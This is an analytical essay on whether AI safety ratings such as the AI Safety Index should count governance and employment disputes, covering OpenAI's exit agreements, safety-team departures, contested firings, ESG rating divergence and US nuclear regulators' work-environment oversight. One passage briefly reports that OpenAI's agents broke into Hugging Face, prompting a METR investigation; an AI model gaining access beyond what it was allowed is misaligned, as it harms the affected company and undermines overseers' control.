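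*The OpenAI Files* also focused on control of the board. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave it "a fiduciary duty to humanity". The compilers feared that restructuring would transfer managerial control to a corporation with duties to shareholders. The nonprofit formally kept control, but the 2023 crisis had already raised the question of whether directors could use that control against the chief executive.

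SB 53 is meant to keep directors better informed. Large developers must share reports from the anonymous channel, and their responses, with officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that a report is not shared with an officer or director it accuses. The sharing requirement gives a board a source of information besides the chief executive, but it does not help directors who know of a danger and cannot act on it.

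The Right to Warn letter doubts that special forms of corporate governance can ever be enough, so it emphasises letting staff speak outside the company. If the board is weak, employees who can warn a regulator reduce the danger, as does a strong board that listens to employees when they face restrictions on speaking out. A company with both a weak board and restricted employees has neither safeguard to make up for the loss of the other.

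### A smaller safety team

Safety researchers test models before release and study how to control more capable future systems. If several leave, the company has to delay its next release, find replacements or do less testing. A company racing its competitors has a reason to do less testing. Losing long-term research may not affect current models, but it may leave the company without a technique it needs several years later.

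Senior safety researchers can also influence decisions. They can ask for more computing power, object to a launch date and persuade other researchers to join. A company that loses them may lose its most effective internal critics. Jan Leike, one of the two superalignment leaders who resigned from OpenAI, complained when he left that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Nolan recounts. If he was right, the departures showed that OpenAI gave safety low priority, as well as reducing its capacity for safety work.

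A company can replace staff who resign or move their work to other teams, so a list of resignations may overstate the loss. A rater would have a stronger case for a lower grade if testing or research also declined.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Silenced staff, a weak board and a small safety team can each make a model more dangerous. A company's record of misleading people affects how much outsiders should believe what it says about its model, even though it doesn't change the model itself. Raters depend heavily on what companies tell them, and even the Future of Life Institute has to take official reports on trust.

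Two developers might each report that their new model gave volunteers no useful help in planning a biological attack, without letting outsiders repeat the experiment. If one of them has misled its own staff to protect its reputation, a reader has reason to trust its report less, because a bad test result would also threaten that reputation.

The inference is weaker if different people were responsible. A lawyer who drafts a harsh contract may have no role in writing up a biological test. The legal risks may also differ. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Illinois will too. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 protects employees, for the first time, if they tell the authorities that a company has made such a statement about its safety framework.

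A developer's general honesty should matter less as independent checks improve. From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The audit must cover internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. A rater with such a report would need to guess less from a company's past behaviour.

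Loss of trust can also outlast the practice that caused it. When OpenAI released most former employees from the exit agreements, it removed an obstacle to future warnings, but the agreements remained evidence of how the company had acted when few outsiders knew about them. This gives a rater some reason to keep counting an old episode after a company has reformed, although years of accurate reporting should gradually restore trust.

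### How far an episode should change an estimate

These mechanisms are reasons to think careless companies have more such episodes than careful ones. The larger that difference is, the more a reader should learn about a company from an episode.

In an example with invented numbers, 30 of 100 AI developers are careless with dangerous models and 70 are careful. A public governance or employment episode occurs at 60% of the careless developers and 20% of the careful ones, which is 18 careless developers and 14 careful ones. If a reader knows only that a developer has had an episode, the probability that it is careless is 18 ÷ 32, or about 56%, up from 30%.

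The absence of an episode is also evidence. Of the 68 developers without one, 12 are careless, so the probability that such a developer is careless falls to about 18%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the episode = odds before × (rate at careless developers ÷ rate at careful developers)

The odds of carelessness start at 30 to 70. Multiplying by 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, gives 90 to 70, which is a probability of 56%.

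The result depends on the assumption that episodes are three times as common at careless developers as at careful ones. Rates of 6% and 2% would also give 56%, while equal rates would leave the estimate at 30%. The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 10% of developers were careless, the same episode would raise the probability to 25%, so a reader who began with a good opinion of a company could accept the evidence and still think the company was probably careful.

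Applying the factor of three separately to the exit agreements, the board crisis and the departures would be a mistake. It would raise the estimate from 30% to 92%, but that calculation is valid only if the episodes are independent among careless developers and among careful ones. The three at OpenAI were closely connected. Ilya Sutskever, for example, sat on the board that dismissed Altman and was one of the two superalignment leaders who resigned six months later.

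## The case against counting them

The main objection to counting governance and employment controversies is that a "safety" score should measure the risk from a company's models, and disputes about staff and directors make it less accurate. A reader who sees a B for one developer and a C for another will probably assume that the first developer's models are less likely to hurt people. That assumption may be wrong if part of the gap comes from a staff dispute in a sales office.

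### Who holds this view

This section reconstructs the full argument from measurement research and raters' choices. SaferAI grades only published safety frameworks and Stanford's transparency index grades only disclosure, so both leave out staff disputes. These exclusions only weakly support the objection, since a rater may think disputes matter but leave them out because they are hard to compare.

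Companies come closer to stating the objection when they defend themselves in particular cases. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination when it fired an executive who had opposed an erotica feature, and Google called one disputed redundancy part of a normal restructuring. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google has often presented high-profile dismissals as security or academic disputes. Each company treats these matters as ordinary personnel business, but it is defending its own conduct, so its statements are poor evidence for a general rule.

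The Future of Life Institute's criteria for choosing indicators partly support the objection. In Summer 2025, the institute looked for indicators that had enough public evidence and were defined clearly enough to evaluate companies consistently. A record of staff disputes meets neither criterion well, although it fits the institute's preference for conduct over promises well.

### How a weak indicator dilutes a score

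Counting staff disputes can make a rating a worse measure of model safety, even though it adds information about the companies. Suppose a rating covers only testing and safeguards, and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with how safe the companies' models are. The rater then adds a record of staff disputes that is unrelated to model safety and to the original scores. If the two components have the same variance and weight, the correlation falls to 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42.

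The damage depends heavily on the weight. If *w* is the share of the score that goes to disputes, and *r* is the correlation between the dispute record and model safety, the new correlation is:

(0.6 × (1 − *w*) + *r* × *w*) ÷ √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

Reporting culture makes up about one twenty-fourth of the Index's overall score if reviewers weigh the indicators in each domain equally. At that weight, a completely uninformative dispute record would lower the correlation only from 0.6 to 0.599. A slightly informative one, with a correlation of 0.2, would raise it to 0.608, but would lower it to 0.57 if it made up half the score.

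These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rater can include weak evidence at a low weight and lose almost nothing, or even gain a little. The objection is much stronger against a rating in which staff disputes can change a company's grade a lot.

### The disputes on the 2026 grading sheet

The Future of Life Institute defines its reporting-culture indicator by whether employees can raise "safety-relevant concerns" without fear. Several cases it gave its reviewers in Summer 2026 have little to do with that.

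In one case, a senior sales employee at Google UK told a London employment tribunal that Google had retaliated against her, and eventually made her redundant, after she reported a manager. He had boasted to clients about his swinger lifestyle and shown them a nude photo of his wife, and Google later sacked him for gross misconduct. Google denied retaliating, and the judge dismissed all three of her claims, including the one about whistleblowing. The institute noted that her claims had been dismissed but kept the case on the sheet.

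A former Google Cloud director, who resigned in February 2024, filed a complaint in a Florida federal court in November 2025. He alleged that his supervisor had "undermined, marginalized and ultimately blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, including frequent intoxication at work.

The Alibaba entry goes back to August 2021, when an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after complaining internally without result. Alibaba fired the manager. In November it also dismissed the woman, accusing her of spreading false information, and ten other employees who had publicised the case internally. The Index rates Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud and AI business, and this happened a year before ChatGPT appeared. Reviewers still cited the company's "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower" in explaining the Governance grades.

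The sheet covers seven disputes, not counting summaries that name no particular case. Four have no reported connection with an AI model: the two Google cases, the Alibaba case, and Meta's legal action over a memoir about Facebook. The other three concern OpenAI's erotica feature, a Google DeepMind engineer who says he lost his job for protesting against military AI work for Israel, and xAI's request that staff film their faces to train its Grok model. Google disputes the engineer's account. None of the seven entries includes a report of a dangerous capability or a skipped safety test.

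The objection therefore applies strongly to this evidence, but less so to the three OpenAI episodes, which involved people who worked on safety or directors who could have stopped a release. A rater could drop the Google and Alibaba cases and still have good reason to count the exit agreements.

### Whether any retaliation deters safety warnings

Supporters of a broad indicator can reply that retaliation over any kind of complaint can also deter staff from raising safety concerns. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost her job after reporting a manager may keep quiet about a failed test. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reasoned this way in Summer 2025, when they flagged past retaliation at Google DeepMind and Meta as a possible "chilling effect" on safety culture.

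The reply is plausible when the same managers and lawyers handle both kinds of complaint, and when staff who work on models know about the case. It is less convincing for a case in a sales office whose staff rarely meet AI researchers, or for one from 2021 that many current employees may not know about. It also applies only to retaliation. If two executives quarrel over strategy and nobody suffers for complaining, other staff have no new reason to stay silent.

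The dismissed tribunal claim is harder to interpret. The judge's decision is a reason not to conclude that Google retaliated, but colleagues may mainly remember that a woman complained, lost her job and had her claim dismissed. An anonymous survey of the people who build and test models would be better evidence than either interpretation of the case.

### Silence at companies that few reporters follow

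The Future of Life Institute applies the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company. It also credits investigative journalists with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed. Even a consistent search will find more disputes at a company that many journalists investigate.

In its Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the availability of information "varies dramatically across regions" and that language barriers could affect its assessment of non-English sources. It called its method "rather Western-centric" and warned that Chinese companies might score lower because the Index rewards self-governance and publication. Counting reported disputes could have the opposite effect, since a company with little coverage appears to have a clean record.

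The Governance grades from that edition fit this worry. Zhipu AI is the company now called Z.ai.

| Company | Governance, Summer 2025 | Governance, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.35 (D+) | F |
| Zhipu AI | 1.35 (D+) | F |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (D) | C- |
| Meta | 0.85 (D-) | D+ |

In Summer 2025 none of the four companies had published a full whistleblowing policy, and the two Chinese companies scored higher than the two Western ones. Reviewers marked down Google DeepMind and Meta in significant part for lobbying against AI safety laws, including the EU AI Act and California's proposed SB 1047. They also raised the two companies' history of retaliation.

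Either disputes or lobbying could account for the result. If reviewers had weighted the domain's five indicators equally, an improvement of 1.75 grade points on any one of them would have brought Google DeepMind level with DeepSeek and Zhipu. The scores are therefore consistent with visibility bias but cannot establish it. Lobbying may also be subject to visibility bias, because journalists and campaigners follow lawmaking in Brussels and California closely.

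The order reversed a year later, after the institute moved lobbying to another domain. Both Chinese companies fell from a D+ to an F, although neither had any reported dispute. The swing suggests that reviewers have no settled way to rate companies they know very little about.

### What a clean record is worth

In the invented example of 100 developers, public episodes occurred at 60% of the 30 careless ones and 20% of the 70 careful ones. A clean record therefore lowered the probability that a developer was careless from 30% to about 18%, assuming journalists watch every developer closely.

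If episodes at little-watched developers become public only a tenth as often, the rates fall to 6% for careless developers and 2% for careful ones. Among 100 such developers, 28.2 careless ones and 68.6 careful ones would on average have a clean public record. The probability that a developer with a clean record is careless is then 28.2 ÷ 96.8, or about 29%. This is close to the 30% probability for all such developers, so a reader learns almost nothing from a clean record.

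A known episode is as informative about a company with heavy press coverage as about one with little, as long as journalists within each group discover the same share of episodes at careless companies as at careful ones. Visibility bias is therefore a good reason to give DeepSeek little credit for a clean record, but not to ignore what is known about OpenAI.

That distinction is hard to maintain in a ranking, which needs a grade for every company. If a rater leaves reporting culture blank for DeepSeek, its grade will be based on different evidence from OpenAI's. If the rater fills the gap with an average score, DeepSeek gets credit that nobody can check.

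### Rewarding companies that hide disputes

Journalists may discover a smaller share of episodes at careless companies than at careful ones, because a company that is careless with its models may also be more willing to silence its staff. Suppose that careless companies hide three-quarters of their episodes and careful companies hide none. The public rates become 15% for careless companies and 20% for careful ones. A known episode then lowers the probability that a company is careless from 30% to about 24%, and a clean record raises it to 31%. In this example, a rating that deducted marks for known episodes would favour careless companies.

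The result reverses only if careless developers hide more than two-thirds of their episodes, which is a strong assumption. Less concealment would weaken the evidence but not reverse it.

Ratings could also encourage concealment, because a company that expects each public dispute to lower its grade has a reason to settle claims privately and attach confidentiality terms. The Future of Life Institute treats a lack of public leaks as a sign of good practice, but fear can also keep employees from leaking. OpenAI's exit agreements may have given it a cleaner public record before May 2024.

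The Index partly protects against this. It counts restrictive agreements against a company, and to reach its highest level of policy transparency, a company must publish how many reports staff made, what they concerned and what it did about them. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. None of the nine AI companies scored above 0 for systematically measuring how well its reporting system works.

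A developer that began publishing such figures would improve its transparency grade but might also reveal disputes that reviewers could count against its track record. The institute gives reviewers no specific rule for disputes that a company disclosed itself, so a cautious company may decide not to publish.

### Counting the same departure twice

OpenAI's loss of safety staff could affect two of its grades in Summer 2025. The Governance evidence on reporting culture covered resignations over safety. Reviewers also cited high turnover on the safety team when they lowered OpenAI's Existential Safety grade to an F, according to the Future of Life Institute. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI "has lost most of its researchers in this area".

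A resignation can reasonably count in two domains. It can reduce the amount of safety research a company does, which belongs under Existential Safety, and the reason for it can reveal how the company treats dissent, which belongs under Governance. The problem arises when reviewers draw the same conclusion in both domains. Reviewers took the turnover, together with broken promises to the superalignment team, as a sign that OpenAI's priorities had shifted. If a reviewer also lowered the Governance grade because of that shift, it counted against the company twice.

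The effect on the overall score was probably small. OpenAI scored 0.67 for Existential Safety, and Anthropic had the highest score, 1.0. Matching Anthropic would have raised OpenAI's overall score by only 0.33 ÷ 6, or about 0.06.

### Disagreement among sustainability ratings

Investors have used ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, since the 1980s. They are a useful precedent for AI company ratings because both are meant to combine conduct, policies and controversies into a single score.

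*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of 0.99. The ESG agencies agreed most on the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, less on social matters such as the treatment of staff, at 0.42, and least on governance, at 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 means that one agency's governance scores account for only about 9% of the variation in another's.

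The researchers then investigated why the agencies disagreed. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. This let them separate three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope:** one agency includes a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- **Measurement:** two agencies assess the same subject differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour-related court cases.
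- **Weight:** two agencies give the same subject different importance.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" isolated differences in measurement by recalculating each pair of ratings with identical weights on the subjects that both agencies covered. Differences in how agencies measured the same subjects accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which subjects they covered for 38%, and differences in weighting for 6%.

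Whether to count OpenAI's episodes is a question of scope. If AI safety ratings were like ESG ratings, agreeing on scope would remove some of the disagreement between raters but leave most of it. Two raters could agree to grade reporting culture and still reach opposite results about Google if one looked at its whistleblowing policy, which scored almost as well as Anthropic's in the 2026 Index, and the other looked at how many staff had taken the company to court.

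Berg and colleagues also found evidence of a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers allowed for differences between companies and between categories. Real quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a company that was good at everything should have scored well with all six agencies. The researchers suggest that how agencies organise their work may contribute.

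The AI Safety Index may be more exposed to this problem, because its reviewers read all the evidence in a domain and give a single grade. A vivid story about retaliation could affect how they judge a company's legal structure or written policy. Outsiders can't test for this because individual grades are confidential, but the institute could look for the same pattern in the grades it holds.

Governance in ESG ratings covers matters such as auditors, executive pay and shareholder rights, while three of the Index's four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The figure of 0.30 therefore does not estimate how closely two AI safety ratings would agree. Weighting, which contributes little to disagreement among ESG ratings, may contribute more among AI safety ratings because the Index's reviewers choose their own weights and can differ widely.

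ESG ratings also have a broader purpose. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that they will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they lack a single measurable outcome. AI safety ratings fall between the two. Risk from models is a narrower subject than corporate responsibility, but raters have no long record of AI catastrophes to check their scores against, whereas credit raters have a long record of defaults. Leaving out staff disputes would help readers by making a safety rating's purpose clearer, but it would not supply the missing outcome data.

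A rating can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude that ESG scores contain useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They also oppose standardising the ratings, partly because that would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. Companies could similarly manipulate a standard deduction for every reported staff dispute by keeping their disputes out of the news.

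## Counting them on conditions or in a separate score

Raters have options between counting every staff dispute and counting none. They can count an episode only when it has a clear link to safety, publish a separate governance score, or leave the grade unchanged and put less trust in what the company says about itself. US nuclear regulators have combined the first two approaches for about twenty years.

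### The connection test

Under a connection test, a rater counts an episode only if it affected at least one of the following:

- **Safety information:** what staff, directors, regulators or the public could learn about a hazard
- **Safety authority:** who could delay or stop a release
- **Safety staffing:** how many people worked on safety, and how experienced they were

The test would remove the weakest evidence from the 2026 AI Safety Index, such as the Google UK tribunal claim and the 2021 sexual assault case at Alibaba, but would keep OpenAI's exit agreements.

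None of the ratings described so far applies the whole test, but the Future of Life Institute's reporting-culture indicator, as written, applies part of it. California and Illinois in effect apply a connection test to people instead of events by protecting employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents.

A rater who adopts the test has to limit how indirect a connection to safety can be. Almost any dispute could discourage someone from reporting a hazard, so a rater who accepts that possibility as enough would count nearly every dispute. A stricter rule would count a dispute only if the people affected worked on safety or had power over a release.

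The rater must also decide whether a company's reasons for firing someone matter. If a company fires a safety researcher for harassment, it has one fewer safety researcher, but a rater who lowered its grade would be punishing it for enforcing its rules on conduct. One solution is to judge staffing by whether the whole team shrank and stayed small, and to count a single dismissal only if the company was restricting information or removing someone who stood in the way of a release. But outsiders rarely know why a company fired someone.

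### Contested dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including biased training data, energy use and fluent text that misleads readers. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She said she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, and that otherwise she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her. Google also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper omitted relevant work and that its authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks.

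Gebru's case passes the test whether or not she resigned, because both sides accept that Google told its own researchers to withdraw a paper about the risks of a technology it was developing. A rater could give the episode less weight if Dean was right about the paper's quality. The public also lost little information in the end, because the paper appeared in March 2021. A rating limited to catastrophic risks could still leave the case out, since the paper mostly concerned other harms.

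The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, depends more on a disputed fact. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the real cause was a memo he had sent to board members after a security incident. The memo argued that OpenAI was badly unprepared for foreign actors trying to steal its model weights and research secrets. He said OpenAI formally warned him for sending it, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

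The case clearly meets the conditions for counting as a safety lapse if, as Aschenbrenner says, OpenAI punished him for telling directors about a hazard, but not if it was a breach of confidentiality, as OpenAI says. The alleged warning may be easier to check than the motive for the firing, since a formal warning normally leaves a written record. If OpenAI did warn him for writing to the board, the episode counts even if the company later fired him for an unrelated leak.

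Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed its planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The company fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Thubron's (2026) *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* also covers her concerns about safeguards for children.

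Adult mode is a safety matter for a rating that covers current harms such as children's exposure to sexual content, but probably not for one limited to catastrophic risk. If it counts, the result depends on why OpenAI fired her. In her quoted statement, she denies the discrimination but does not give another reason for the firing, so the link to adult mode is inferred from the sequence of events. That is weak evidence, because someone who opposes a product can also have committed misconduct. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing had also asked it to reconsider the release, so the company would have heard objections without her. If OpenAI did retaliate, the main effect was on safety authority, because it removed a senior executive who opposed a launch.

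A more recent case at OpenAI shows a different problem with the test. On 1 October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

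The three researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

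Here both sides connect the firings to what staff told outsiders, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules. The case is harder to judge because the same disclosure could be both a leak and a safety warning. The researchers had warned that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control, and OpenAI closely guards those designs. Even the "Right to Warn" letter says staff should protect trade secrets.

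Later events may be better evidence than either account of the motive for the firings. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use the firings to justify reducing outside oversight, while OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with external safety assessors. If OpenAI signs the contracts and the assessors can speak freely with staff, less safety information will be lost.

Raters also need a rule for unresolved cases. When the evidence is mostly one person's claim, listing the case as unresolved is fairer than reducing the deduction in proportion to the rater's doubt. If the deduction for proven retaliation is a full grade point, and a rater thinks the employee's account is 40% likely to be true, the company would lose 0.4 points over an accusation that is more likely false than true. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes such a case, a lawsuit in which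 a former xAI engineer says the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok.

### A separate governance score

A rater could publish a governance score beside the safety score without averaging the two. The AI Safety Index already gives each company a Governance grade, but it averages that grade with five others, all weighted equally.

Averaging can hide differences that matter to a reader. Suppose company A averages 2.4 across the five other domains and scores 1.0 for Governance, while company B averages 2.1 and scores 3.0. Company B comes out ahead overall, with 2.25 against 2.17, despite its lower average outside Governance. A hospital choosing a model might care most about the averages outside Governance, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect might pay more attention to company A's 1.0.

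Separate scores also keep weak evidence about staff disputes out of the safety score, and they prevent a company from making up for poor testing with a well-written whistleblowing policy. Raters do not have to agree on how much a board crisis matters compared with a failed safety test, because readers can decide for themselves.

But journalists and customers often want a single grade, so the governance score may get little attention, and it would still suffer from visibility bias. Some governance evidence also belongs in a safety score. If OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, that is relevant to whether the company would release a dangerous model. A rater could count evidence about who can stop a release in the safety score and move only staff and boardroom disputes to the separate one.

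Zach Stein-Perlman lists integrity incidents on a separate page but does not score them. In its sustainability ratings, the financial data company LSEG publishes one score for environmental, social and governance performance, another for controversies in the news, and a third that combines them. It gives controversies at large companies less weight because those companies attract more press coverage. Raters of AI companies could make the same correction, but they would have to estimate how much extra coverage a company like OpenAI gets.

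### Less confidence in unverified claims

The third approach is to leave a company's grade unchanged but tell readers how much it depends on the company's own statements. This suits cases where a company misled people or hid information, because these cases are the most directly relevant to whether outsiders should believe its reports.

To apply it, a rater divides a grade into the part that outsiders have checked, *V*, and the part that rests on the company's own claims, *U*. If *t* is the share of those claims that the rater believes, the grade that the evidence supports is:

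supported grade = *V* + *t* × *U*

Suppose two companies each have a grade of 3.0, and outsiders have checked evidence worth 1.8 points at the first and 2.7 at the second. If both hide something serious and the rater's trust in their unchecked claims falls from 90% to 60%, the first company's supported grade falls from 2.88 to 2.52, while the second's falls only from 2.97 to 2.88. The rater would still publish a B for both, but mark the first low confidence and the second high confidence. Publishing 2.52 as the grade would turn the adjustment into an ordinary deduction.

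This gives companies a reason to let outsiders check their work. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to the Hindustan Times. Evidence in the published findings would move from *U* to *V*, and anything OpenAI redacted would stay in *U*.

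The Future of Life Institute takes official reports as truthful, which amounts to setting *t* at 1 for every company. Financial auditors do not make that assumption. Under ISA 580, the international auditing standard on written statements from management, an auditor who doubts managers' integrity must consider how far to rely on what they say. Medical research offers a precedent for presenting the result. Many researchers use a system called GRADE to report a treatment's estimated effect alongside a separate rating, from high to very low, of how certain the evidence is.

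The main weakness is that nobody knows the right value of *t*. The rater in the example had no measurement to justify 60% instead of 80%. The method also has little effect on a company that publishes almost nothing, because it makes few claims to doubt. And it does not cover every way an episode can increase risk. If a company loses half its safety team but reports the loss honestly, readers have no new reason to distrust it, even though it may now test its models less thoroughly.

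### How US nuclear regulators treat the work environment

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced a similar question about nuclear power plants. According to an article in Power Magazine, the NRC issued a policy statement in 1996 on workers' freedom to raise safety concerns without retaliation. It now monitors whether each plant has a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise such concerns and managers promptly review and resolve them.

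The NRC's staff manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), sets out how this affects a plant's rating. The agency places each plant in one of five columns, from normal oversight in Column 1 to unacceptable performance in Column 5, where the plant may not operate. The column depends on inspection findings and on performance indicators that the plant's operator reports every quarter. Staff grade each finding by its importance to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high).

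The work environment is a "cross-cutting" area, meaning that it can affect every part of a plant's safety. The other two cross-cutting areas are human performance and how well the operator identifies and fixes problems. In those areas, the NRC records a pattern of concern, which it calls a theme, only after at least 20 findings on human performance or 12 on fixing problems in a year. For the work environment, any one of these is enough within an 18-month period:

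- an inspection finding with a work-environment cause that affected more than one person
- a "chilling effect letter", in which the NRC tells an operator that workers may be afraid to raise concerns
- serious enforcement action over discrimination, which here means punishing someone for raising a safety concern

An AI rater could borrow the NRC's condition about how many people a problem affected. When NRC staff apply it, they consider the roles of those people and the number of complaints received. OpenAI's exit agreements would easily meet this condition because they covered departing employees generally. A single disputed dismissal would meet it only if it affected other staff, for example by making them afraid to speak.

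The NRC responds more strongly if the problem continues. It first describes the theme in its assessment letter to the operator. It reviews these themes twice a year and normally opens a formal "cross-cutting issue" when the same work-environment theme appears in four consecutive reviews, though it can hold off if the operator has made enough progress. Once an issue is open, the NRC can ask the operator to commission an independent assessment of its safety culture. If the issue persists, senior officials can meet the company's board of directors. Staff follow up using the inspection procedure *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup*, and the NRC uses the results in its regular assessments of the plant.

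A poor work environment cannot by itself move a plant to a worse column. An exception approved by senior officials can change how the NRC responds to a plant, but not its column. Suppose workers are afraid to report a faulty pump, and an inspector later finds that it could have failed in an emergency. The danger from the pump can move the plant to a worse column. The NRC considers the workers' fear separately, as a sign of why nobody fixed the pump. A plant can therefore stay in Column 1 while the NRC presses its operator to stop retaliation.

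The NRC's method combines a connection test with a separate track for the work environment. It also retires old episodes better than the AI Safety Index's 24-month rule does. Even within the 18-month window, a theme based on a chilling effect letter or enforcement action ends if NRC staff conclude that the operator has dealt with the problem and it no longer reflects current performance.

AI raters could not copy the NRC's method exactly, because the NRC has inspectors at each plant and can investigate workers' complaints itself. It also has detailed evidence about the physical condition of a reactor, so it has less need to include the work environment in the main rating. AI raters know less about the models they judge, which gives them more reason to rely on evidence about the organisation.

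The NRC has also considered looking at culture earlier. An internal team reviewed the agency's safety culture programme, including how culture indicators correlate with plant performance. It recommended that the NRC be allowed to evaluate safety culture independently at plants in Column 2, where problems are still minor, if circumstances justify it.

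## OpenAI's exit agreements and what they kept from the public

As written, OpenAI's exit agreements pass the connection test because they restricted what people who had worked on its models could tell outsiders. It is harder to establish whether they kept any safety information from the public. The terms were harsh and secret, and at least one former researcher thinks signing probably had some effect. But no public evidence shows that a signatory knew of a specific hazard and kept quiet because of the agreement.

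### How the agreements worked

Piper (2024) revealed the agreements in a Vox report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, on 17 May 2024. Five days later, Vox published the company documents behind the report.

OpenAI gave employees much of their pay as equity units that vested over time. Because the company was private, employees could sell these units only in tender offers, which were occasional sales that OpenAI arranged. OpenAI had leverage over people who left because it claimed the power to cancel their units and it decided who could sell.

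The founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose all their vested equity. A general release normally only waives legal claims against an employer, but OpenAI's also barred employees from disparaging the company for life and required them to keep the agreement itself secret.

Staff often had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI refused. It told another, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

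One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own the equity but might be unable to sell it for years, and OpenAI could impose this restriction without winning a court case. The holding company's documents also gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to cut any dismissed employee's equity to zero.

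*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses. They barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A derogatory statement can be true, so accuracy was no defence. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer.

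The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement more effective, because a journalist who heard no complaints from former OpenAI employees could not tell whether they were content or had signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

A court might not have enforced these agreements. One signatory, who had moved to the AI evaluator METR, reported legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up. Contract law generally requires each side to offer something new, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the release had been a condition of the equity from the start. But few people with a week to decide and their savings at stake would want to fight this in court.

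### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he said was roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

Even a threat that OpenAI would probably never carry out could deter most people in his position. Someone with $1.7 million at stake who saw only a 5% chance of losing it by speaking out would face an expected loss of $85,000, usually with no personal gain to offset it.

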